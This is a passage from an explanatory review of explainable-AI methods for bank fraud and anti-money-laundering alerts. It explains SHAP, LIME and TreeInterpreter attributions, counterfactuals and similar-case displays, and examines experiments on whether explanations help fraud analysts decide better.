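The contributions in the table are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to models, under the name SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP divides the score among the facts about the payment in the same way.

Imagine telling the model one fact at a time and noting how much its expected output changes with each. The change depends on what the model already has, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. In symbols, the contribution of fact i is

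φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of facts that leaves out i. |S| is the number of facts in the set, and v(S) is the model's expected output when it has only those facts. The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller whole number down to 1, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. Five facts have 5! = 120 orders, so for a particular pair of facts the share is 2! × 2! ÷ 120, or 1 in 30. The second bracket is the change in expected output when fact i joins the set.

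The new payee and new device show why the averaging matters. Honest customers often pay somebody new or buy a new phone, so either fact alone is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose that a new payee alone adds 0.8 to the log-odds and a new device alone adds 0.5, but that together they add 3.7, because the combination is typical of a stolen login. Suppose also that the other three facts add the same amount in any order. If the payee comes first, it adds 0.8 and the device adds the remaining 2.9. If the device comes first, it adds 0.5 and the payee adds 3.2. The averages are 2.0 for the payee and 1.7 for the device, as shown in the table.

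Most of that 3.7 comes from the combination, but the list of contributions shows it as two separate reasons. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem and offers a further calculation that gives each pair of facts its own number. A bank could use it to write "a new payee and a new device together", which is closer to what an investigator would think.

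Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once: the contributions add up to the model's output, a missing fact contributes nothing, and a fact's contribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the fact has more effect. These conditions cover only how SHAP divides the score, so an explanation can meet all three even when the score is wrong.

### How do SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter differ?

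With 111 measurements, no computer could work through every order. For most models, SHAP estimates the average from a sample of orders. For models made of decision trees, each a series of yes/no questions, Lundberg and colleagues found a fast way to calculate the exact values. They calculated that general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of computer time to keep random error low when explaining the predictions for one of their medical datasets.

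TreeInterpreter is simpler and works only on tree models. It follows the payment down the tree and, at each question, credits the fact being checked with the change in the expected output. The software's page on PyPI (2015), a public software library, describes the prediction as a "bias", meaning the starting value, plus one contribution per measurement. SHAP's contributions add up in the same way, but TreeInterpreter considers the facts only in the order in which they appear in each tree. Lundberg and colleagues show that facts near the top of a tree get too little credit when the output depends on a combination of facts. The problem shrinks as the number of trees grows.

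It can also make two versions of a model hard to compare. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) compares two small example models that use fever and cough. Cough has more effect in the second model, yet TreeInterpreter's method gives it less credit. After a model update, a bank using this method could see the contribution of a new device fall even though the device now has more effect on the score.

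LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, works on any model. The software makes up thousands of variations of the payment, perhaps with a familiar device or a smaller amount, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula, a weighted sum of a few facts, that comes as close as possible to the model's outputs. The quantity it makes as small as it can is

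Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a variation, f(z) the model's output for it, g(z) the simple formula's output and w(z) a weight that is larger for variations close to the real payment. The weights in the simple formula are the explanation.

A developer has to choose what counts as close, and different choices can give different explanations. LIME also generates its variations at random, so it can explain the same payment differently on two runs unless the developer fixes the random numbers, as Jesus and colleagues did. If the model's scores vary in a complicated way even among payments very similar to this one, no simple formula will describe them well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result.

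The three methods can disagree about a model whose behaviour is completely known. For the combination of payee and device described above, they would give these contributions in log-odds:

| Method | New payee | New device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| TreeInterpreter, if the tree's payee question comes first | +0.8 | +2.9 |
| TreeInterpreter, if the device question comes first | +3.2 | +0.5 |
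| LIME | +2.4 | +2.1 |

The LIME row assumes that the software tried all four combinations of new and familiar equally often, and halved a combination's weight for each fact that differed from the real payment. LIME's contributions don't always add up to the model's output. Here, its formula would give the payment a 34% chance of fraud instead of the model's 40%.

The methods disagree more on real fraud data. Jesus and colleagues compared the six facts that each method picked for the same payment. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53% in common, LIME and SHAP 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5%, or fewer than two facts in six. One measurement appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations, so an analyst will learn little from seeing it. TreeInterpreter's most common measurement appeared in 45%.

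### What doesn't an attribution show?

An attribution describes how the model reached its score, but people can easily mistake it for an account of what happened. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most methods measure association and that people often misread the results as causes. The late hour adds 0.9 to the log-odds because fraud is more common among payments made at that hour. If a fraudster has talked the customer into paying, waiting until noon would lower the score without making the payment safer.

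A contribution to the score is also not evidence of wrongdoing. Every fact in the table for the 02:10 payment could be true of an honest customer paying a builder from a new phone. If staff write "new device, +1.7" as the grounds for blocking an account, they have recorded why the software raised the score, but the bank would still need to say what the customer did.

An attribution can't show how reliable the score is either. Suppose the developer had trained the model on data with far too much fraud, as in the earlier example, which made the model's odds about 200 times too high. That error adds 5.3 to the log-odds of every payment. The starting value rises to −0.9 and the total to 4.9, or 99%, while all five contributions stay the same. The analyst would read the same reasons beside "99%" as beside "40%", and they would seem to support either figure equally well.

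Attributions can expose some faults, though. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message format and had nothing to do with religion. Fraud staff could notice a similar fault if, say, a branch code kept appearing among the top reasons. They would need to see it on many alerts, and somebody would have to collect their observations.

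There may also be no single correct attribution, especially when facts overlap. Suppose new devices always come with new internet addresses, and the model uses only the device. One version of SHAP replaces each unknown fact with values from other payments, which gives the device the full 1.7 and the address nothing. Another version estimates the unknown facts from the known ones. Because the address reveals the device, each gets 0.85. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only when the facts are independent. Both are correct answers to slightly different questions, but an analyst who saw the second list would wrongly think the model had used the address.

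Sarpong and Commey also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the typical correlation between two methods' rankings was below 0.5. Pousette and Rosendal found that their three methods gave the same fact the same rank only about 10–20% of the time. A bank should therefore pick one method, keep its settings fixed and tell staff which reasons tend to appear together. Small differences in rank between the second and third reason are not useful to an analyst.

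### The smallest change that would have cleared the alert

A counterfactual explanation describes a version of the payment that would have led to a different result. According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), this version must change the system's output while differing as little as possible from the real payment. For the example bank, the software would look for the smallest change that takes the score below 700, or the probability below about 4%. Most methods search by trial and error and rules of thumb, so they may miss the smallest change.

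Take the same invented model and assume that a familiar payee or device adds nothing.

| Change to the 02:10 payment | Log-odds | Probability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sent in the daytime | −1.3 | 21% | Still an alert |
| Usual amount | −2.0 | 12% | Still an alert |
| Familiar device | −3.3 | 3.6% | Approved |
| Familiar payee | −3.6 | 2.7% | Approved |

An analyst couldn't work this out from the list of contributions, because without a new device, the new payee also loses most of its effect. Subtracting only the device's 1.7 from the total would leave a probability of 11%, enough to keep the alert. The software has to run the model again with the changed fact.

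The result is more useful than the attribution in one respect. An analyst who reads "From a familiar device, this payment would have gone through" learns that the whole alert could depend on whose phone it is, and the note in the file is relevant to that question. The analyst still has to consider whether the customer or a thief told the bank about the phone.

Either of two changes would clear this alert, so showing only one could mislead. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025), which uses counterfactuals to diagnose faults in water pipes, notes that when several counterfactuals are valid, it is often unclear which to show, or how many. Pousette and Rosendal decided against using counterfactuals for money-laundering investigators partly for this reason.

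*Fair Recourse for All* (2026) says a good counterfactual changes the result, is realistic, and involves only a few small changes that the person concerned could carry out. Changes the person can carry out are useful to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to do next. A fraud analyst mainly needs a change that the bank can verify, and should be careful about repeating it on the phone, because advice such as "use a familiar device next time" could also help a thief.

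In money-laundering work, a counterfactual might change particular payments or only a summary figure. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a laundering-detection system that originally used one sentence template for both. When only a summary figure changed, the software wrote in its draft for the authorities that the alert rested on "0 related payment(s)", as though there were transactions to report. The developers now use separate wording for such cases, which warns that the figure does not identify any conduct to report.

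Counterfactuals can also test whether another explanation is connected to the decision. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* removes an item the system cited as critical evidence and runs the system again. If the reasons and the decision don't change as expected, the item probably didn't affect the original decision. The paper also makes changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering equivalent transactions, and checks that the decision stays the same.

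### Similar past cases

Past cases show the analyst outcomes, which an attribution lacks. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) presents a display that shows earlier cases resembling the current alert, so that analysts can judge how far to trust the model's prediction. Fraud analysts at a major Dutch bank considered it useful and easy to use. There is no known later test of the display with bank staff.

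The researchers matched cases on their explanations instead of their raw details. An earlier alert for £2,400 at two in the morning may look similar to the 02:10 payment, but its score may come from an overseas payee. Another alert, for £900 at noon, may be a better guide because it has a new payee, a new device and an amount far above what the customer usually sends. A simple way to find such cases is to add up the gaps between two payments' contributions and choose the cases with the smallest totals. The matches depend on the attribution method, so using LIME instead of SHAP could produce different ones.

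If four of ten matching cases were fraud, the margin of error on that 40% rate is about 30 percentage points either way. The details of the cases, such as a note that a phone call settled three of them in two minutes, are more useful than the rate. But if colleagues closed most of the earlier alerts without much investigation, showing those cases will encourage the next analyst to do the same.

### The customer's usual behaviour

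Software can compare a measurement, such as the amount or the number of new payees, with the same customer's figures for an earlier period without using a model. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* gives an example of a reason that a bank could defend with this comparison: the money moving through an account each hour rises sixfold, and the account then pays seven new recipients within half an hour. An investigator can confirm this from the account statement.

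A comparison with a customer's past payments depends on the period it covers. A payment of £2,400 looks extraordinary for a customer whose largest in the past 30 days was £310, but it may be her fourth of that size in eight years, after a car, a holiday and a boiler. A short period can also include the crime itself, so that a thief's month of small payments looks normal. New accounts have no past payments to compare, and they include many of those that criminals open to move money.

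### A map of linked accounts

Laundering often shows up in the connections between accounts, and a list of facts about one account describes these badly. A map shows each account as a point, with a line between two points if money has passed between them. The analyst can see money arriving from many accounts and leaving for one, or travelling in a circle.

Some models use these connections directly. In their thesis, Pousette and Rosendal studied a graph neural network, a model that repeatedly combines each account's data with its neighbours' data. After two rounds, an account's result also reflects its neighbours' neighbours. They explained the results with GraphSVX, a method related to SHAP that assigns a contribution to each neighbouring account and each measurement. Neighbours with large contributions tended to be launderers themselves, so an investigator could sensibly check those accounts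 next. Pousette and Rosendal evaluated the explanations on simulated accounts and did not test whether investigators worked better with them.

A link alone proves very little. Five other customers paid the payee of the 02:10 payment this week, so the payee's account could be collecting stolen money, or it could belong to a busy builder. The analyst could tell which by asking those customers about their payments. The map shows the analyst which customers' accounts to check, but it can also cast suspicion on people whose only connection is a shared landlord or plumber.

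### A proposed alert package

A bank can combine several kinds of explanation. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* proposes that every alert include the three largest SHAP contributions, how the same measurements have changed from the account's previous 30 days, and whether other detectors also found the transaction unusual. This information is meant to go straight into the report to Rwanda's Financial Intelligence Centre. The design was developed on simulated transactions, and the paper reports no test with analysts.

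The first two parts complement each other. "Amount: +1.6" means little to most people, but "£2,400, against a previous maximum of £310" gives the same reason in a form they can check. Three contributions may be too few, however. The Rwandan model's most influential measurements included both the amount and its logarithm. If both were in the top three for an alert, two of the three contributions would give the same fact.

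The agreement of other detectors is the weakest part. One detector, an autoencoder, learns to reconstruct ordinary transactions and flags any it reconstructs badly as unusual. Another, an isolation forest, flags transactions that are easy to separate from the rest. In a test where each raised about one alert per 10,000 transactions, 27% of the autoencoder's alerts were laundering, compared with under 1% of the isolation forest's (one in about 128). A further model trained to combine all the scores gave the unusual-transaction detectors almost no weight, because they added little information beyond the main score.

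The paper still recommends showing that the detectors agree, to strengthen the written case. An analyst who reads that two other detectors agree will probably take this as independent confirmation, even though all of them use the same transaction records. A bank that adopted this part of the design could print each detector's past precision beside its result. Agreement from the isolation forest would then appear with the figure "1 in 128".

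## Do explanations help fraud analysts decide better?

Proposals such as the Rwandan alert package assume that analysts decide better when they can see the reasons for a score. An experiment to test this needs cases that show the score alone, because if analysts who have a score and an explanation beat analysts who have neither, the whole improvement may come from the score. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that Lundberg and colleagues did not include score-only cases in a 2018 experiment with five anaesthetists. The anaesthetists did better with a risk model and its explanations than with neither, but nobody could tell what the explanations had contributed.

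Only two known experiments, by Jesus and colleagues (2021) and Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022), have made the full comparison using professional fraud analysts. Both used the same three analysts, who reviewed payments to a large online shop, not a bank.

### An early test with students

Before either experiment, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tried the comparison on students in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*. In their first experiment, 102 students in an introductory machine learning course judged "alerts" from a model that flagged people as earning more than $50,000 a year. The students saw five facts about each person and the model's score, and said whether the model was right. They then saw a SHAP explanation and answered again.

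The students were right 59% of the time before seeing the explanation and 61% of the time after. The researchers had decided that a difference under 5 percentage points would not matter in practice, and their test ruled out a larger difference. The explanations didn't make the task feel easier either. Students rated their mental effort at 4.8 on a nine-point scale with an explanation and 4.7 without. A second experiment brought the total to 159 participants and again found no significant difference in performance.

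In written reflections afterwards, the students said they relied mainly on the facts about the person, then on the model's score. They took an explanation that matched their intuition as evidence that the model was right. When an explanation seemed odd, they mentally adjusted the score. One group, for example, thought a probability was too low because the model had treated a capital gain as evidence against a high income. Weerts and colleagues found the reliance on the score worrying because raw scores are often poorly calibrated.

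Five facts are few enough to read without help. A fraud analyst whose model uses 111 measurements might gain more from knowing which ones to look at, so the students' results could not show whether explanations help fraud analysts.

### The 2021 experiment: half the payments were fraud

Jesus and colleagues took 1,300 past payments with known outcomes from the shop's review band. The analysts could accept or decline each payment. They saw only the payment data for the first 200 payments, and the data and the model's score for the next 200. For the last 900, they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, the three attribution methods compared earlier.

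The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent, which means that tossing a coin would give an accuracy of 50%.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught (recall) | Honest payments declined | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 seconds |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 seconds |
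| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 seconds |

The score made the analysts 15 seconds faster, but their accuracy fell to little better than chance. The p-value for this fall was 0.08, which means that if the score made no difference to accuracy, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 8 times in 100. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05. Jesus and colleagues set the limit at 0.10, so they counted the fall as significant, but many other researchers would not.

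Explanations appeared to recover much of the lost accuracy, but the gain over the score alone was not significant even at the 10% level, so it may have been due to chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as statistically significant, contrary to the 2021 paper's results.

The score also seemed to make the analysts disagree more. All three reviewed about an eighth of the payments in each sample. On these shared payments, any two analysts gave the same verdict 77% of the time with the data only, but 63% of the time with the score. The 63% is no better than chance. The analysts approved 77% of these payments, and two people who each approved that share at random would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Agreement rose to 85% with LIME, 69% with TreeInterpreter and 64% with SHAP. But the shared samples were small, as Jesus and colleagues acknowledge, and agreement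 doesn't show that the decisions were correct, since analysts can all approve the same fraudulent payment.

The analysts' opinions did not match these results. They rated LIME the least helpful for deciding quickly, although agreement was highest with it. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the analysts disliked how often LIME repeated the same measurements. TreeInterpreter got the most positive answers but had the lowest accuracy of the three.

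### What the 2022 experiment changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues, whose team included several of the 2021 researchers, thought the first experiment had departed too far from the analysts' real work. They brought back the three analysts and gave them payments they had not seen. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, matching the shop's actual rate for such cases. The model scored payments from 0 to 1,000. The shop automatically approved those below 500, which were 82% of the total, and declined those above 617, another 3%. The experiment focused on the payments in between.

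The analysts could now escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they could at work. The researchers used 500 payments in each of seven conditions and repeated the 2021 sequence: data only, then the score, then explanations. After each decision, they also asked the analysts how sure they were and whether they had enough information.

Two of the seven conditions used placebos, or dummy explanations. One listed six of the model's measurements chosen at random. The other listed facts that had nothing to do with fraud, such as the number of cents in the price or whether the amount contained a 4, and marked each at random as raising or lowering the risk. If analysts do as well with these as with real explanations, the content of the real ones isn't helping them.

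### Counting mistakes in money

Accuracy treats a missed $5 fraud and a missed $5,000 fraud as the same mistake. It also treats a missed fraud as no worse than a declined customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret (PDR), the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what the shop would have earned if every decision had been right:

PDR = [(β + δ × λ) × H + α × F] ÷ [(1 + λ) × T]

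H is the total value of honest payments that the analysts declined, F the total value of frauds that they approved, and T the total value of all honest payments. The other letters are weights, which the researchers based on the shop's records and the analysts' advice:

- λ = 3. An honest customer's future orders are worth three times the present one.
- β = 0.5. There is a 50% chance that a declined customer won't complete the purchase another way.
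- δ = 0.1. There is a 10% chance that a declined customer never returns.
- α = 3. A missed fraud costs three times its value, because the shop loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud or penalties.

The paper prints α as −3 but describes it as a penalty. The value has to be positive for a missed fraud to increase the regret.

With these weights, declining an honest payment costs the shop 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value, and missing a fraud costs 3 times its value. Suppose an analyst reviews two orders, one for $200 from an honest customer and one for $50 placed with a stolen card. The most the shop could earn, including future orders, is 4 × $200 = $800.

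| Decisions | Loss | PDR | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve the honest order, decline the fraud | $0 | 0% | 100% |
| Decline both | 0.8 × $200 = $160 | 20% | 50% |
| Approve both | 3 × $50 = $150 | 19% | 50% |
| Decline the honest order, approve the fraud | $310 | 39% | 0% |

Declining both orders costs about as much as approving both, but only because the fraudulent order is small. If that order had also been for $200, approving both would cost $600, a PDR of 75%, and accuracy would still be 50%.

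The weights also imply that the shop should decline a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 3), or 21%, because declining is then cheaper than accepting. The cut-off in the earlier bank example was 4%, because that bank lost far more from a missed fraud than from stopping an honest customer. A bank using PDR would have to work out its own weights.

### The score saved time, and the explanations cost some of it

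| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught (recall) | PDR | Average time | Escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 77% | 49% | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 82% | 49% | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 82% | 38% | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 81% | 41% | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 83% | 39% | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 2.6% |
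| Data, score and random measurements | 83% | 39% | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 81% | 30% | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 1.6% |

This time the score helped, cutting the average time by 28 seconds and raising accuracy by nearly 6 points. Accuracy rose mainly because the analysts declined 12% of honest payments instead of 19%. They caught no more fraud than before, though, and missed fraud costs this shop the most. The change in PDR was not significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the score reflected the same warning signs the analysts were already noticing, so it gave them little information they would not have worked out themselves.

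Accuracy is again a poor measure when most payments are honest. An analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. But if frauds and honest payments are worth the same on average, approving everything gives a PDR of about 13%, worse than any PDR in the table.

None of the explanations significantly improved PDR, accuracy, recall or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts down by about 16 seconds per payment, and TreeInterpreter by about 14. LIME added 6 seconds, which was not a significant difference. An extra 16 seconds per payment adds nearly four and a half hours of work a day for a team that reviews 1,000 payments daily.

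These times include ten minutes that the researchers added for each escalated payment to represent a senior colleague's work, and they assumed that the colleague was always right. This adds 35 seconds to the average with data only, where 5.9% of payments were escalated, and 13 seconds with the score, where 2.2% were. About 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer escalations. Without the added time, the averages would be roughly 44 seconds with data only, 38 with the score and 42 to 49 with a real explanation. Reviews with explanations would still be slower than those with the score alone, but the score would save much less time in a bank where escalation is quick.

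### Analysts felt surer anyway

After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They gave the top rating, "I'm sure", for 12% of payments with the data only and 24% with the score. With explanations, the share rose to 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME, although the increase for SHAP was not significant. The analysts also rated the information on the screen highly for 54% of payments with the score alone and for 60% to 68% with an explanation.

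Analysts were most confident with LIME, but it had the highest PDR. That difference was not significant either, so LIME may not have done harm. But a bank that chose among the three methods by asking its staff would have picked LIME without evidence that it improved their decisions.

With the placebo explanations, the analysts were about as sure as they had been with the score alone. They rated the quality of the information far lower than in any other condition, even though they still had all the payment data. They could tell a sensible explanation from nonsense, yet their decisions were about as good with either, and they did not escalate more payments when the explanation was useless.

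Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the time the placebos appeared. That would explain the similar results at the end, but the SHAP explanations came first, before the analysts had time to lose interest, and did not help then either.

### What the analysts wanted instead

In interviews afterwards, one analyst said the explanations could be useful for choosing which part of the payment data to check. Another stopped using them when they didn't make sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read each explanation carefully and checked it against the data, but expected to work faster after coming to trust them.

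The researchers suspect that this checking accounts for some of the extra time. At least some of the analysts confirmed facts in the explanations that they might have accepted unchecked on a normal working day. A bank may want its staff to check, but the extra seconds are more likely to help if analysts spend them on evidence the model didn't have, such as the note about the new phone in the 02:10 example.

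The analysts asked for explanations that they could easily compare with other payment data and with their team's usual way of deciding. They also wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been on past payments. One suggested putting all the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling. The later version of the study, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, presented at the 2024 AAAI conference, describes this as a second use for feature attribution, which could help software rearrange the screen so that the analyst sees the most relevant data first. These experiments did not test that idea.

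### Why did the two experiments disagree?

The different fraud rates explain part of the disagreement. For example, if the analysts in 2021 had reviewed a sample with 15% fraud, and had caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of honest payments, their accuracy with the data only would have been 0.15 × 36% + 0.85 × 84% = 77%.

| What the analysts saw in 2021 | Accuracy with 50% fraud | Accuracy recalculated for 15% fraud |
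| --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 62% | 77% |
| Data and score | 51% | 72% |
| Data, score and an explanation | 57–60% | 78–80% |

The analysts did best with the data alone in the original sample, but with explanations in the recalculated one. This is because they declined fewer legitimate payments when they had explanations, and legitimate payments make up most of the recalculated sample. Neither ranking shows which screen is best for the shop, because that depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. The 2022 experiment measured PDR for this reason.

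The recalculation doesn't explain the opposite effects of the score. Even with 15% fraud, the score would have lowered accuracy by 5 points in 2021, but it raised accuracy by nearly 6 in 2022. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial sample misled the analysts, whose experience would have led them to expect far less fraud. An analyst who approves 77% of a sample that is half fraud cannot be right more than 73% of the time, even if every declined payment is fraudulent. But this expectation should also have affected the analysts when they saw only the data, so it does not fully explain why the score lowered their accuracy.

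Chance is another possible explanation, since the 2021 comparison used only 200 payments with each screen and its p-value was close to the significance threshold. The analysts also had more practice with the experiment by 2022. The second result deserves more weight because it came from a larger and more realistic sample, but it is still a single result from the same three people.

### How much weight can three analysts carry?

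Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, too few to give different people different screens, so they randomly assigned payments to the conditions. The results show how these analysts would probably handle more payments from the same shop, but not how other analysts would do. The researchers found the same pattern in the time differences after allowing for the possibility that one analyst was unusually slow or fast. The three analysts were the partner organisation's entire staff for this work, and all were experienced. An explanation might teach a beginner something that an expert already knows.

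Every analyst also went through the stages in the same order. The share of payments they approved rose from 72% with only the data to 81% with the score, then to 82–85% with real explanations and about 86% with the placebos. The different screens could have caused this rise, but so could growing familiarity, boredom or the lack of real money at stake. One analyst said the experiment was much less stressful than normal work because there were fewer payments to review in the time available.

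Recall fell from 49% with the score alone to around 40% with the explanations. If explanations made analysts miss one more fraud in ten, no bank should use them, but the result is hard to interpret. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the fall represents seven to nine cases. For SHAP, the drop was 11 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The gradual rise in approvals may also have reduced recall, which was lowest with the irrelevant facts, one of the last conditions.

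The experiment could also have missed a small benefit, because with 500 payments in each condition, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is about 5 points. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that these explanations help experienced analysts much.

The experiment also tested only the cases that were hardest for the model to classify. A score between 500 and 617 is a weak indicator of whether a payment is fraudulent, so explaining it may add little. Analysts might get more from an explanation of an unusually high score, which they could confirm or reject by checking one fact. The experiment covered only feature attribution, so the results don't apply to counterfactuals, similar past cases or maps of linked accounts.

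Finally, the analysts received no feedback during the experiment, although at work their managers regularly told them how they were doing and showed them specific mistakes. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose a test in which analysts practise with each kind of explanation and get a performance review before the researchers start measuring. No known experiment has done this with fraud analysts.

### Has anyone tested this since?

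No known later experiment has compared the decisions professional fraud or money-laundering staff make when they see only a score with those they make when the score is explained. The shortage of analysts is one obstacle. Some researchers simulate analysts with software, although Jesus and colleagues warn that the simulation may only reflect its developer's intuition.

The closest later study, *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), measured the opinions of 24 anti-money-laundering professionals who reviewed explanations of suspicious cryptocurrency activity. They rated explanations that traced a path of connected transactions higher on every measure than explanations that listed features. They said that with the list, they had to work out for themselves what the person behind the transactions was trying to do. The paper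 reports that all the differences were significant at the 0.001 level, but its results for one case include p-values as high as 0.012.

A clear preference like this is useful to a designer. The paper also says the results confirm that the explanations are ready for audits and for use by staff, but ratings can't establish that. The analysts in the 2022 experiment also felt better informed with explanations, yet they decided no better. The results instead suggest that path explanations are worth testing in an experiment that measures decisions.

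Staff experience with a working system is consistent with this. Analysts who used the money-mule detector in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* found charts of SHAP values slow to interpret, and the developers added written summaries. Nguyen (2025), in a Utrecht University thesis, argues that existing visual tools often serve data analysts better than decision-makers, and describes a prototype for money-laundering investigators.

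Bagashvili (2025), in *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, compared work with and without a chatbot among 52 anti-money-laundering employees at a bank in Georgia. The five tasks included reading contracts in several languages and tracing who owned a company. The chatbot helped with the work itself, so even a large benefit would not show whether explanations of risk scores help. The design is also unclear, because the summary describes two randomly chosen groups but the analysis uses paired tests, which normally compare two results from the same person. The study does show that a bank can find 52 specialists for an experiment, many more than the three in the fraud studies.

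Research on explaining fraud models has grown quickly, but little of it measures what staff do. *Explainable AI in Insider Financial Fraud Detection Models*, a review by Ofori, Brown-Acquaye and colleagues presented at a 2026 cyber security conference, examined 107 studies published between 2015 and 2025. To be included, studies had to test their method on real or simulated data, but they didn't have to involve users. The most common measures were accuracy, used in 48 studies, and ROC-AUC, used in 45, which measures how well a model ranks frauds above honest cases. Researchers can calculate both without showing anyone an explanation.

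The review doesn't report how many studies recruited users, but it notes that researchers seldom consider user satisfaction or whether explanations are faithful to the model. SHAP was the most common explanation method, used in 34 studies, while LIME was used in 15. Neither method improved the three analysts' decisions. Ofori and colleagues conclude that opaque models weaken analysts' trust and make investigations harder. That may be true, but researchers can't test it with ranking measures such as ROC-AUC.

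*The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026), presented at the information systems conference AMCIS, describes a planned experiment with human participants but reports no results yet. Participants will read a short scenario about an AI system that detects accounting fraud. The scenario has four versions, in which the system is either accurate or inaccurate, and either explained or unexplained. The researchers will then measure how much participants trust the system's output.

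The most useful comparison for a bank will be between the inaccurate system with an explanation and the inaccurate system without one. If participants trust the explained version more, the explanation has raised trust when it should have lowered it. However, the announced design measures trust rather than decisions, so it won't show whether those participants would miss more fraud.

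## Do explanations help people calibrate their trust in other work?

The experiments with fraud analysts involved only three people. Researchers have tested explanations on thousands of other people, in tasks such as predicting incomes, checking news claims and answering logic questions. These tasks differ a lot from reviewing a payment, but the results show how much explanations usually add to a system's advice and when they might add more.

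### What do the pooled results show?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments measure performance in different ways, researchers convert each result to a common scale. One such measure, Hedges' g, is roughly

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If it were 10 percentage points, a g of 0.6 would mean a difference of 6 points, and a g of 0.07 would mean less than 1 point.

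*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine papers. People who had a system's advice and an explanation did much better than people working alone (g = 0.59), but hardly any better than people who had the advice without an explanation (g = 0.07, margin of error −0.15 to 0.30). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself.

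In some of the nine papers, systems that counted as "explained" displayed only a confidence level, including one version in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier. The results also varied so much that the researchers would expect the true effect in a new experiment to lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. Explanations might therefore help a good deal in some settings and do harm in others.

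One of the nine papers, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020), looked at whether people could tell right advice from wrong. They could to some extent, but an explanation did not significantly improve their ability. People's accuracy depended most on how accurate the system was.

Later reviews cover more experiments and reach similar conclusions. Haag (2026) pooled 27 papers in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Among the 7,706 participants in the comparison of advice with and without an explanation, adding one improved performance only slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or a set of similar examples) made no significant difference.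 A bank therefore can't use these averages to choose among the kinds of explanation described earlier.

### Is a person with a system better than either alone?

A bank might also ask whether it needs both the analyst and the system. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with a system did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the system (g = −0.23).

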